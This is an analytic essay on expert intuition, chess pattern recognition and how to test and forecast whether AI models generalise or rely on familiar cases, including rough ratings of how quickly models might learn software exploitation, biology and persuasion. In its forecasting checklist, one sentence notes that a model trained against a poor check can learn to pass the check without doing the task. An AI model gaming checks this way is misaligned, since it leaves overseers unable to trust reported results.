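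Recognition probably matters less in this game than in chess. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call the game relatively simple. A short list of features is enough to model it, whereas a chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns. The players also had only about 100 games in which to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect chess and Go experts to rely on specialised knowledge too, because those games have many features that people notice only after long experience or teaching.

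### How patterns make deeper search possible

Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, had already proposed how recognition could produce deeper search. His computer model, SEARCH, simulates how a player with a given number of chunks would look ahead, without playing chess itself, and calculates how deep and fast the search would be.

The simulated player starts from the position on the board. If a chunk or template matches, it supplies a move at once; otherwise the player has to find one with slower rules of thumb. The player then imagines the move, which takes two seconds, and looks for patterns in the new position, which may supply the next move. The mental image fades as the search continues. The line ends when the image becomes too vague, when no further move comes to mind, or when the player has evaluated the position. A familiar pattern can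 provide this evaluation quickly, while rules of thumb take ten seconds.

With 150,000 chunks, which Gobet treats as roughly grandmaster level, templates supply 62% of the moves, smaller chunks 23% and rules of thumb 15%. Templates also help the player remember what the search has found and restore a fading image, and they let the player think about whole types of position instead of one move at a time.

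Recognising familiar patterns can also shorten search, because a player who sees that a position is lost has no reason to analyse it further. In the simulations, average depth still rises with skill, but by less and less, which agrees with the small differences researchers have found between strong and weaker players. Charness followed one Canadian player for nine years as his rating rose from 1,600 to 2,300 and found no significant increase in depth, perhaps because a small increase is easy to miss in a single player. The simulated results also vary widely when the sample is small, as they do in studies of real players.

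The model's timings show why the effects of recognition and thinking time multiply. Imagining a line of six half-moves takes 12 seconds. Judging the final position adds almost no time if the player recognises it, and 10 seconds if not. The table gives the number of complete lines a player could examine, ignoring time spent on anything else.

| | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the final position | 2 lines | 15 lines |
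| Has to work out how good it is | 1 line | 8 lines |

With the extra time, the player who recognises the position can examine 13 more lines, while the player who does not can examine only seven more. Recognition also increases the depth gained from extra lines. In the formula for depth, doubling the number of lines adds one half-move for a player who recognises enough to consider only two moves at each turn, but half as much for a player who considers four. This would explain why specialists look further ahead in their own openings, and it fits the finding that the stronger player's advantage shrinks when both have less time.

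### Using both changes on an AI model

A forecaster can make the same two changes to a test of an AI model, by limiting how much it may reason before answering and by replacing familiar problems with unfamiliar ones that follow the same rules. The chess results are a reason to make the changes together as well as separately. Suppose a model solves 40% of familiar problems and 10% of unfamiliar ones with little reasoning, and 80% of familiar problems with a lot. If more reasoning adds a fixed 40 percentage points, the model should solve 50% of the unfamiliar problems when it reasons at length. If more reasoning doubles the share it solves by recognition, it should solve 20%. A model that has learned a general procedure might solve 80% of both kinds of problem.

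A capability can also grow faster than expected when improvements multiply. If a new model examines each possible course of action in half the time, and its developer gives it twice as long to think, it can examine four times as many. A forecaster who tested each improvement alone and added the gains would expect only three times as many.

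## Judging whether a field's skill can be learned from cases

Chess is well suited to learning from cases because the rules never change, players see thousands of positions, and every game has a clear result. In some other fields, people practise for decades without becoming more accurate. A forecaster needs to understand why these fields differ to judge whether an AI model could learn a dangerous skill from cases.

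Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust experienced professionals. Gary Klein studied experts who made good decisions under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, including those of experts. The two compared their evidence for several years and, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

### How fire commanders decide

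In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have too little time to list their options and weigh them. The researchers expected the commanders to compare just two. In fact, most commanders thought of only one, and it was usually enough. Klein's account of how they did this is called recognition-primed decision, and it has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to fires they have fought, or imagined, over more than ten years.
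2. The match brings one plausible action to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular fire and looks for problems.
4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or moves on to the next most plausible action and imagines that.

Suppose a commander first thinks of sending a crew up the main staircase. The commander imagines the climb, realises that the flames would reach the landing before the crew, and switches to a ladder at the back window. This plan looks safe, so the commander orders it without asking whether a third would be better. The commander finds each plan by recognition and tests it with a short look-ahead search, as a chess player does.

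Researchers have since found the same process in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. But these field studies usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, so they are better evidence of how respected professionals decide than of how often their decisions are right.

### Cues that experts cannot name

Fire commanders can often tell how flames will spread or that a house may soon collapse. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words, so asking experts to explain their decisions gives unreliable answers. Klein and other researchers instead use cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for finding out what an expert noticed and what else influenced the decision, often by going through real incidents in detail.

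Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used these methods with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. By asking about specific incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, then created a training programme for new nurses.

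A language model trained on the medical literature of the time would have missed some of these cues, and might have learned the wrong signs from adult cases. Once the researchers wrote the cues down, a model could have learned them from text. Tacit knowledge can therefore limit a model for years, and that limit can end quite suddenly when someone records the knowledge or gives the model the measurements and images that experts learn from.

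A written list may still leave out part of the skill. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases. Trainees did better if they read a list of the features in a photograph before looking at it. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, probably because it drew their attention to irrelevant features they would normally ignore.

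### When simple formulas beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

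Grove and colleagues later compared the two methods in 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of these tasks offered only weak cues and that the formulas were often wrong too, so the results do not mean that the clinicians overlooked obvious signs.

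Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The scores came from 861 patients whose diagnoses were already known. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict the clinician's judgements, not the true diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to.

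The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same case twice may judge it differently, while a formula always gives the same answer. A clinician's judgement *J* can be written as

*J* = *M* + *e*,

where *M* is the formula's prediction and *e* is everything else that affects the judgement. If *e* is unrelated to both *M* and the truth *Y*, the correlations between them obey

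*r*(*J*, *Y*) = *r*(*M*, *Y*) × *r*(*J*, *M*).

Suppose the formula has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth and 0.80 with the clinician's judgements. If *e* is uncorrelated with the truth, the clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.32 with the truth. To beat the formula, the clinician would need good reasons for departing from it often enough to raise the correlation between *e* and the truth above 0.13. Goldberg's result suggests that most departures were noise.

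An AI model that learns by imitating experts may become more accurate than they are if it learns what their judgements have in common and not their inconsistencies. A forecaster should not assume that human performance is the upper limit just because all the training examples came from people.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. An expert can recognise a situation correctly only if it offers reliable cues and the expert has been able to learn them. This gives two conditions for skilled intuition:

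- The environment must be regular, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions.
- The person must have enough opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so a commander can learn the signs. Stock traders have a harder task, because any public information that predicts a share's value should already be in the price. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. A field can still be regular enough to learn from when it involves chance. Poker players cannot know the next card, but they can learn which bets pay off on average.

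The conditions apply to tasks, not to whole professions. James Shanteau reviewed evidence of expertise among test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, and of poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. For nurses, physicians and auditors, there was evidence of both. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices, for example, but poor at spotting signs of fraud.

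Practice can even make people worse if the feedback is misleading. Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked when the feedback leads them to the wrong lesson. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician was giving these patients the disease by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between, so each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

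That physician's mistake suggests that confidence is no guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive. According to Larrick and Feiler, predictions that people make with 90% confidence typically come true only 70% of the time. A forecaster should therefore judge experts by how regular their field is and whether they have had the opportunity to learn its patterns, not by how sure they sound.

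### A checklist for AI models

The need for regularity is the same for models as for people, but models have other ways to practise. A model can study records of far more cases than a person could see in a lifetime, and thousands of copies can attempt tasks at once. It may also pick up regularities too weak for people to notice, as formulas do. To judge whether a model can learn a skill from cases, a forecaster can ask four questions:

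1. **How regular is the field?** If cues do not predict results, more cases will not help.
2. **How many recorded cases exist?** The most useful records include the outcome and cover failures as well as successes. Otherwise a model cannot learn what separates them.
3. **Can a program check success automatically?** If so, a model can learn from its own attempts without waiting for a person to judge each one. A poor check creates a wicked environment, in which the model learns to pass the check without doing the task.
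4. **How fast and cheap is a trial?** If a trial takes one minute on a computer, 1,000 copies of a model can complete 1.44 million in a day. If it takes two weeks in a laboratory that can run 100 at once, the total is about 2,600 in a year.

Regularity limits how accurate a model can become, while the other three answers affect how quickly it approaches that limit. Combining the ratings into a single score would hide this difference. The ratings below are rough judgements about whole fields.

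| | Regularity | Recorded cases | Automatic checking | Speed and cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploitation | High: programs usually respond in the same way to the same input | Many: public code and reports of past flaws | Good: a test system can often register whether an attempt succeeded | Often minutes, at low cost |
| Laboratory biology | Medium: the underlying laws are stable, but living material and handling vary | Mixed: many papers, but few records of failures or manual skill | Poor: most results need physical measurements and expert interpretation | Often days or weeks, at high cost |
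| Persuasion | Low to medium: the same argument affects people differently | Mixed: vast amounts of argument, but few measurements of its effect | Fair: surveys can measure changes of opinion, but need human participants | Minutes per conversation, plus payment |
| AI research | Mixed: code is predictable, but the value of a new idea is not | Many for code and papers, few for failed projects | Good for code with clear tests, poor for choosing research questions | From minutes to months |

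On these ratings, a forecaster would expect progress to be fastest in software exploitation and slowest in laboratory biology. Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which fits the first expectation. In biology, a model may learn from text how to plan experiments and interpret results long before it can teach manual skills. Only trials with people in a laboratory can show how much help such a model gives.

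### Uneven success in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use, and it provides a test of the checklist on individual tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

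The high success rate for monitoring fits the checklist. Training runs produce a steady stream of measurements, many faults probably recur, and a large developer has records of earlier runs. But serving code also does well on the checklist, because models can learn from a great deal of public code, and a program can test whether new code works and how fast it runs, often within minutes. A forecaster who relied on the checklist would have expected similar success rates on the two tasks, but they differed by 54 percentage points.

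One likely reason is that monitoring depends mainly on recognition, while writing serving code requires many correct decisions in a row. An agent that gets each decision right 79% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets six in a row right only 24% of the time. OpenAI's engineers describe a similar contrast in their Performance Factory, where agents look for and repair slowdowns in ChatGPT. The agents find the cause, but OpenAI calls fixing it the hard part.

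The serving tasks may also have been longer, but length alone is unlikely to explain the 54-point gap. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each doubling in length lowers the completion rate by 11 percentage points, the serving tasks would have to be about five doublings longer, or roughly thirty times as long, to produce that gap. Monitoring may also be easier to get right because nothing is wrong for much of the time.

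In March, agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise in completion rates since then can't be attributed to better agents alone.

### Why AI out-persuaded experts

Persuasion is a harder test of the checklist, because the checklist's ratings suggest that models would learn it slowly. Yet Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI had already overtaken strong human persuaders. In their experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further opinions moved after these conversations than after a chat about a neutral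 topic.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

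Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume, which the checklist does not cover. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect. This is only a correlation. The experiment with limited models is strong evidence that speed and length matter, but it does not show whether the number of claims matters more than their other effects.

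Speed cannot explain why the limited models did as well as coached elite debaters. The models may have learned enough facts and arguments from text to reach that level without seeing how each argument affected its audience. The researchers also told them to focus on providing information, a strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective. The models therefore benefited from many human trials, even if they had not learned the strategy themselves.

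Another possible reason is that human persuaders have little chance to learn what works. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, but did no better than tournament players who had practised for about three hours. Their experience may have transferred poorly to typed conversations with strangers. The only persuaders who learned how far they had moved people's opinions were 43 debaters whom the researchers later coached. In two four-hour sessions, these debaters practised against the AI, saw the measured effect of their earlier conversations and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then used 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

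Poor feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Canvassers normally find out whether someone will give, so they should have had good feedback. They raised donations by about 7 pence per person, compared with about 21 pence for the AI.

These results come from typed conversations between strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who trusts them. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A forecaster interested in lasting political influence should expect much less from a single conversation than the first results suggest.

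The checklist helps estimate how readily a model can learn a skill, but when the model overtakes experts also depends on how good they are. Meehl's formulas beat clinicians at tasks on which neither was very accurate. A forecaster should also ask how much better experts perform than beginners, and whether speed or volume would give a model an advantage even if its judgement were no better. Volume could help someone who can try many software targets at once, but it helps much less in a laboratory, where equipment and time limit the number of attempts.

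## Testing whether a model depends on familiar cases

A field that suits learning from cases may also suit learning a procedure, so the checklist cannot show which kind of skill a particular model has. To find out, a forecaster needs a familiarity test, which compares the model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases that obey the same rules. A model that follows a procedure should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on stored patterns should do worse on the unfamiliar cases.

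### How to build the test

Suppose a teacher wants to find out whether Ann or Ben has memorised products. The teacher can compare their scores on two-digit products that often appear in books, such as 25 × 24, with their scores on products that seldom do, such as 47 × 83. Ben needs four single-digit products for either, so he should score about the same on both kinds. If Ann learned her products from books, she will do worse on the rare ones. Longer numbers are a poor test, because Ben's scores also fall with length.

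The same approach works for an AI model, in four steps:

1. Keep the rules fixed. The task should have rules that a program can check, and they should be identical for every case.
2. Vary how common the cases are. Without access to the training data, the forecaster has to estimate this from public records, such as a database of games.
3. Control for difficulty. Unfamiliar cases should need as many steps as common ones. If they can't, the forecaster should measure how much harder they are.
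4. Include baselines. Random choice gives a lower limit and a strong specialised program gives an upper one. Results from people show how much unfamiliarity harms someone who certainly knows the rules.

The baselines help to correct for difficulty. If *R* is the average loss from random choices, *E* the loss of the strong program and *M* the loss of the model, then

share of the gap closed = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *E*).

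Suppose random moves lose 100 points in common positions and 500 in unfamiliar ones, the model loses 10 and 50, and the strong program loses nothing in either. The model loses five times as much in unfamiliar positions, but it closes 90% of the gap between random moves and the strong program in both, so the larger loss reflects the difficulty of the positions. Gobet and Simon controlled for difficulty more neatly by using mirror-image boards, which preserve every attack and defence, but few fields have such a symmetry.

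### Three grades of chess position

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, ran a familiarity test on general-purpose language models. They used 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three grades:

- Known openings, which had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between players rated 2,200 or higher.
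- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side. None of these were in the database, but they still looked somewhat like the early part of a game.
- Random boards, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each received a position as a line of text and had to name the strongest move without tools. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped this loss at 1,000 and assigned the maximum to every illegal move, which they treated as equivalent to losing the game.

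The two newest models did well on known openings and badly on random boards, even though the rules were the same.

| | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

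The GPT models showed the same decline. They also improved much faster between generations on familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71% on known openings but only 9% on random boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70% and 6% respectively. A forecaster who had tested only known openings would have greatly overestimated how fast the models were improving at chess in general.

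### Why random boards are harder

Some of this decline would occur even in a player that did not depend on familiar cases. As an upper baseline, Pleiss and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that combines a neural network with look-ahead search. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss was about 14 times as high in its worst grade (53.7) as in its best (3.9). With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 16 times as high on random boards as on known openings. The size of GPT-5's ratio is therefore weak evidence that it relies on familiar positions.

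The comparison with random play is more informative. When the researchers counted only legal moves, GPT-5's loss on known openings was about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. On random boards, none of the GPT models did better than random play without further reasoning.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because judging whether a move is legal requires no strategy. But when a player's king is under attack (in check), the player must end the attack immediately, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the known openings. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards came from positions where the player was in check.

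In positions without a check, illegal moves were still more common on random boards than after random moves, but the difference was smaller. GPT-4o's rate was 51.7% on random boards and 32.7% after random moves. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains some of the illegal moves, though far fewer than one would conclude from the headline figures. A better test, which the researchers propose, would use rare positions that can arise in real games and match them to common ones by number of pieces and legal moves.

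The study also had no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect a particular kind of check, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed both groups, but errors stayed below 1%. This suggests that people can apply a rule correctly in an unfamiliar format if they have time, but it does not show how often they would overlook a check on a crowded random board, or how much worse their moves would be.

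Finally, the Claude and Gemini results come from the lowest reasoning settings available. At these settings, a model may fail at a procedure it could carry out with more reasoning, just as Ben may know how to multiply but get the answer wrong without paper.

### What reasoning added

To see how much reasoning helps, Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Its average loss fell by 72% overall. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that each extra token reduces the loss by the same proportion.

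| | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average loss | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens per position | 3,400 | 11,800 | 17,000 |
| Tokens needed to halve the loss | 1,600 | 4,300 | 11,300 |

The model used about five times as many tokens on random boards as on known openings, but improved by a smaller percentage. Per 1,000 tokens, the loss fell by 22.5 percentage points on known openings and 3.8 on random boards. The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly helps models make better use of what they have memorised.

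But the result is the opposite when measured in pawns. Reasoning saved about 0.4 pawns per move on known openings and 5.5 on random boards, where the model had far more to gain. That is roughly 0.12 pawns per 1,000 tokens on known openings and 0.32 on random boards. Forecasters need both measures, because either one alone can mislead them about how much reasoning helps with new problems.

The rate of illegal moves also suggests that reasoning did more than retrieve memorised positions. Each answer gave its move in two notations. In one of them, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on random boards fell from 65% with minimal reasoning to 12.4% with moderate reasoning. No model's training data could have included many boards like these, so better recall of similar positions does not easily explain such a large fall. More likely, the model could already check whether a move was legal, but not reliably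 without working through it.

Most of the remaining errors were failures to deal with a check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check. Where there was no check, the lowest rate of illegal moves for any model was 0.9%.

On random boards, two generations of development from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the loss by 14% in total, while allowing GPT-5 a moderate amount of reasoning reduced it by a further 65%. A forecast based on the models' performance without reasoning would have missed most of this improvement.

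### Networks trained only on chess

Networks trained only on chess follow the rules much more reliably on unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves in more than 500 million positions. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece, such as one with three white queens. Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move.

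| Kind of position | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with sets of pieces absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

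The network's moves followed the rules even on the strangest boards, but they matched Stockfish's much less often. Matching Stockfish is an imperfect measure of strategy, because several moves may be about equally good. On the shuffled starting positions, 89% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's ten best. On the boards full of knights, White is so far ahead that many moves probably win.

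Complete games give a better measure. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In another variant, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture them all. The network came last at Horde, against opponents based on a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. It still made legal moves 96% of the time and won 76 of its 250 games as Black.

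Against people and programs on the website Lichess, the shuffled start seemed to weaken the network much less. It ranked above 48.5% of players at ordinary chess and 42.9% at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and become weaker without them, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position. If so, a model's rank among people can hide its dependence on familiar cases, because people depend on them too.

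An earlier project produced much stronger play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion moves. The network scored each legal move without look-ahead search and reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps because they took more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes.

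Ruoss and colleagues tested a much smaller network, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960. Its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player 515 points behind would score about 5% of the available points against the stronger player. The drop is more than twice the 200 points that human experts lose outside their own openings. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because they come from different sets of games. The larger network's rating might also have fallen less with the shuffled pieces.

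### Why rules transfer better than strategy

In chess, each movement rule concerns one piece and a few squares. A knight moves the same way whether there are two knights on the board or fifteen, and this rule applies in millions of the positions a chess network is trained on. But the value of a move depends on the whole arrangement, so a few changes can turn a good move into a bad one. Choosing good moves therefore requires more stored patterns or more search than following the rules does.

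Some rules also require the player to consider several pieces and look ahead to what the opponent could capture next. A player in check may make only moves that stop the attack, and a pinned piece may not move if that would expose the king. Mészáros and colleagues found that all of their network's illegal moves on unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, although it made this mistake in only 4 of 342 cases. GPT-5's illegal moves after reasoning were also concentrated in positions with a check. This suggests that unfamiliarity impairs rule-following most when a rule depends on several facts at once.

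What a network learns also depends on what its training rewards. Ruoss and colleagues normally let their networks choose only from a list of legal moves. When they removed the list, networks trained to copy the best move chose legal ones at least 99.5% of the time. A network trained to evaluate moves did so at most 10.5% of the time, because its training had included no illegal moves. A system can therefore play well without being able to tell which moves are legal.

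Narrow training probably explains part of the chess network's advantage over general language models, for which chess games are only a small part of the training data. But the tests also differ. On the boards full of knights and rooks, the opponent has only a king, so the network is never in check, which makes those boards much easier in this respect than Pleiss and colleagues' random ones. Even when it was not in check, GPT-4o made illegal moves on more than half of the random boards, compared with at most a tenth for the chess network on any of its unfamiliar boards. Researchers would have to give both kinds of model the same positions to measure the effect of training properly.

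A forecaster should therefore record separately whether a model's steps are valid and whether they achieve anything. Valid steps on unfamiliar cases suggest that a model knows the basic rules, but not that it can plan well. If a general model has since practised one field intensively, it may behave more like the chess network than like an ordinary language model, so earlier results may not apply to it.

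### Small changes to easy questions

Late-2026 models can produce new mathematical proofs but fail some questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four questions has an original and three versions with different names, wording or layout but the same logic and about the same difficulty. People answered the originals correctly 90.8% of the time.

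The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models was 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Most of this drop comes from requiring more correct answers, not from dependence on familiar wording. On average, the five models answered a question correctly on all four attempts about 95.5% of the time. If failures on the four versions of a question were independent, the models would pass all four versions 83% of the time (0.955⁴), slightly less often than they did. The original questions were also new, and they were about as hard for the models as the variations. The exam is therefore a good test of reliability, but it does not compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones.

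The wrong answers provide some more direct evidence. In about 8% of them, a model either gave the answer to a well-known puzzle and ignored a detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Chess experts make a similar mistake when a familiar solution prevents them from finding a better one. But the models made such errors in fewer than 1% of all attempts. They misread pictures much more often, in 73% of wrong answers. Another AI model classified the errors, so these figures are approximate.

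### New games without instructions

The best late-2026 models also do extremely well at ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, publishes the results.

| Date of result | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
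| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 also made illegal moves on 72% of the random chess boards. Within months, newer models were solving nearly all of the unfamiliar games, so a forecaster should not assume that the weaknesses Pleiss and colleagues found still apply to the best models.

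ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played the benchmark's games. Astra wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation of its own, then used these notes to plan sequences of actions, so it was working out a procedure for each game as it played. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from tests with about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill or experience at puzzles.

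Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on it, despite scoring 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are earlier puzzle sets without interaction. A high score on one test of novelty may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another, particularly if the second requires exploration as well as reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules. But it has no matching set of familiar games, so it can't measure how much better the models would do with relevant experience. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are simpler than most real tasks because they have fixed rules and clear goals. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games since the launch, which would make the test less novel for those models.

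### Faults that can spoil a test

Even a test with well-chosen cases can give the wrong result if the conditions are unsuitable. For example, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that made random legal moves. Models had to request the board or a list of legal moves, then submit a move in a set format. Models specially trained in reasoning won 45% of their games. The others won fewer than 1%, but they forfeited 72% by failing to give valid commands or moves, so their results reflect trouble with the format as well as with chess. The best model rated against a chess engine, o3 with low reasoning effort, reached only 758 Elo.

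Several faults can make a model seem more or less dependent on familiar cases than it is:

- An unsuitable format can hide skill. When Kolasani and colleagues gave o4-mini the board as a line of text instead of a diagram, its score against the random opponent rose from 73% to 95%. Unusual boards may also produce text that a model reads less accurately, so Pleiss and colleagues' results could partly reflect trouble reading the position.
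- A limit on the length of answers can affect unfamiliar cases more than common ones. Claude reached such a limit on 40% of Pleiss and colleagues' random boards and on none of the known openings. Without those answers, its illegal moves on random boards fall from 72.0% to 54.3%, although the remaining boards may have been easier.
- Poor access to memory can make a capable model look weak. Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own written notes between steps, but 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over such settings. François Chollet of ARC Prize considers general settings fair if they are available to all users, but not software designed for the benchmark.
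- Supposedly new cases may already be in the training data. In Ruoss and colleagues' project, 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set also occurred in training, mostly from early in the game. Such overlap makes unfamiliar cases look easier. Labelling rare cases as common has the opposite effect on the common group, and either mistake makes the model seem less dependent on familiarity.
- Selecting cases that defeated earlier models can exaggerate a weakness. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models had failed, so their results do not show how often models fail easy questions in general.
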